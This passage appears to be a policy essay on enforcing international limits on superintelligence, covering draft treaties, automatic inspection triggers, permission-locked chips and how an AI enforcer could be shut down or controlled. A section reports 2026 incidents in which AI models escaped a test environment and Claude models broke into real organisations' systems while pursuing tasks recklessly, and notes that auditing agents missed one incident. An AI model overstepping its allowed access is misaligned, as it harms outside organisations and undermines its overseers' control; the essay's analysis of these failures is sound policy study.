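| Governing council | 15 states, including the Security Council's five permanent members | The United States and China, with room for others |
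| Approval of an inspection at a suspected site | Majority vote | Consensus |
| Who may use force | Any party with credible evidence | Any party with credible evidence |
| Review of the use of force | By the council, afterwards | By the council, afterwards |
| Part given to machines | Helping to monitor chips | Helping to monitor chips |

Both allow a party to sabotage a forbidden project with a cyberattack, seize its chips or destroy them in a military strike. Force is a last resort after measures such as sanctions, except in an emergency. The attacker must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop, and the other parties promise not to retaliate. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) notes that members only have to "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" against countries outside the agreement, and do not have to enforce the ban on those countries themselves.

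An inspection therefore needs the council's approval, but a single government can decide to launch an air strike. Scher and colleagues argue that a project to build superintelligence could move very fast, and that no agreement can stop a state from defending itself anyway. The attacker would still act on its own judgment of what another country might have, as the United States and Britain did in Iraq in 2003. The evidence could be harder to read than it was in Iraq because, as Scher (2025) acknowledges in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, the same chips can do harmless or dangerous work. If the council also needed consensus to condemn a strike, the United States or China could block any finding against itself.

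Both drafts treat these attacks as self-defence. A country that never joined the agreement has not accepted that interpretation, and many international lawyers rejected a similar argument for the strikes on Iran. Scher and colleagues cite those strikes, Stuxnet and Desert Fox as precedents. These show that governments are willing to carry out such attacks, but they are poor evidence that the attacks work, since inspectors stayed out of Iraq for four years after Desert Fox.

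Neither draft gives a machine any part in deciding to use force. An older draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), would have governments develop and test ways to detect and halt dangerous AI development quickly. None of these drafts is close to adoption. When Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026) published a version of the 2025 agreement in July, they wrote that the political will for it did not yet exist.

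*How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, came out of the same April 2026 event as the rankings of arms control treaties. It proposes a global network that would monitor electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing, and automatically trigger an inspection if it detected an anomaly. The trigger is meant to be automatic because governments have tended not to demand inspections of a violator backed by a great power.

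The parties would still have to decide how sensitive to make the trigger. But a false alarm would lead only to a wasted visit, as in the Sinai, so this is a much safer use of automation than connecting the same network to missiles.

### Chips that need permission to run

Enforcement could also work through the chips. Scher and colleagues describe two ways to do this, though their draft includes neither. American and Chinese officials could install switches that let either country permanently shut down the other's large chip clusters. Or manufacturers could build a lock into every new AI chip, so that it stopped working unless several countries kept approving its use. If one country left the agreement, the others could withhold their approval.

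Stopping chips doesn't kill anyone directly, although it could endanger people if hospitals and power grids come to depend on AI. Withholding approval is also easier to reverse than an air strike, because the other countries can turn the chips back on if they find they were wrong.

The risk of a wrongful shutdown depends heavily on how many approvals are required. Suppose five countries share the decision, and each independently has a 2 per cent chance in any year of wrongly withholding approval, through a fault or out of spite. If all five must approve, the chips will wrongly stop in nearly 10 per cent of years. If any three are enough, this happens in less than 0.01 per cent of years, but a violator that can vote for itself then needs approval from only two other countries to keep its chips running.

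Scher and colleagues expect that chip owners could get around today's remote monitoring. Until it improves, inspectors would have to stay on site or the chips would have to be switched off. Chips already in use would also need new controls, and inspectors would have to find those chips first.

Chip locks are much better suited to enforcing limits on AI than limits on tanks, which can run without AI chips. A lock could disable an autonomous weapon that depended on a licensed chip, but few armies would give a rival that power. Ukraine objects even to an American company limiting its use of Starshield. A government that expected a rival to shut down its military computers might also attack while the computers still worked.

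### How AI agents behaved in 2026

Recent incidents bear on how far AI agents can be trusted with enforcement. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. On 30 July its competitor Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during tests. Anthropic reported a fourth case in September.

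Claude had been told during the tests that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. In its September assessment, Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment. It also gave METR, an independent evaluation group, wide access to investigate.

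People caused part of the problem by giving the models false information and a task that involved breaking into systems. The models also lacked some of the safeguards in the public versions and controlled no weapons. Simple software that identifies drones for a gun receives no instructions about simulations that it could misread, so the incidents are weak evidence of how it would behave.

They are more relevant to an AI system that plans or commands enforcement. Its makers would have to train and test it largely in simulations, because they cannot stage real wars. If the system kept treating its surroundings as an exercise, it could order a real strike without due caution. An enemy might also try to persuade it that a real attack was only a drill.

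Anthropic had used AI agents to search 141,000 transcripts for incidents, and they missed the fourth one, according to Infosecurity Magazine. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found no others. Proposals to have one AI system audit another's treaty decisions would need to allow for similar misses.

Adding more agents may not help. *Aligning AI Teams* (November 2026) found that teams of agents scored 24 percentage points lower on safety than a single agent, largely because they tested less and found and fixed fewer problems. Adjusting for those three behaviours reduced the gap to about 4 points, which was no longer statistically significant. Making one agent responsible for safety brought a team's checking closer to a single agent's.

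The study covered office and software work, so the gap may be much larger or smaller in a military system. But the same pattern appeared when the helicopters were shot down over Iraq in 1994, after the lead pilot took his wingman's vague reply as confirmation that they were Iraqi. *Treaty-Following AI* describes a similar danger, in which each agent in a team decides that its own part is legal even though the whole operation breaks the treaty. An enforcer built from separate agents for sensors, law and targeting would need one of them, or preferably a person, to be responsible for the whole decision.

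These models all came from one year. Later ones may be more careful, but they may also control more. The incidents and language models' tendency to escalate in wargames are together a good reason not to give today's agents authority over weapons, but they don't show whether a future system could be trusted with it.

### An enforcer that no party can switch off alone

Even a very reliable AI enforcer would sometimes be wrong, so somebody has to be able to stop it. But if any party can do so, a violator will switch it off, and the others cannot rely on it. Preventing any single party from stopping it makes the threat of punishment credible, but also makes a mistake much harder to correct.

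One answer is joint shutdown, in which the enforcer stops when the parties agree that it should. This works well when a fault threatens all of them. But if the enforcer wrongly identifies country A as cheating and begins to destroy its missiles, A will want to stop it at once, while B may refuse to agree, either because it is glad to see the missiles destroyed or because it sincerely believes that A is cheating.

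The parties could also give the enforcer's authority an expiry date. If they had to renew it every year, a fault that appeared at a random time would last six months on average unless somebody stopped it another way. Monthly renewal would cut that to about two weeks, but any party could then end enforcement within a month by refusing to renew.

The draft superintelligence agreements have no end date but are reviewed every three years. A country that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice and give up or disable its large chip clusters. The remaining members may still attack it if it later tries to build superintelligence.

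A national veto over each use of force would prevent some mistakes, if governments had time to use it. It would also restore the protection for violators that Baruch wanted to abolish in 1946. The parties could limit the veto to lethal force and let the machine impose milder penalties by itself, such as withholding approval for chips. That would be much safer, but a government willing to endure the milder penalties could keep cheating, which is the problem an AI enforcer is meant to solve.

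An enforcer that could compel great powers would have to be stronger than any of them, so whoever controlled it would control them too. That might be the company that trained it, the country that housed its computers or an engineer who had hidden an instruction in the model. Scher and colleagues accept that even their agreement, which has no AI enforcer, could help authoritarian governments by centralising AI chips and tracking researchers, but they think an unrestricted race to superintelligence would concentrate power more. Treaty-following agents largely avoid this problem because each government controls its own agent, but for the same reason they cannot stop a government that is determined to cheat.

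The need for software updates would force the parties to address early on who controls the enforcer. Any complex program has faults, so somebody must be able to change the enforcer after it starts work. If one country can do this alone, it can rewrite the rules in its own favour. If every country must approve each change, a country that benefits from a fault can block the fix.
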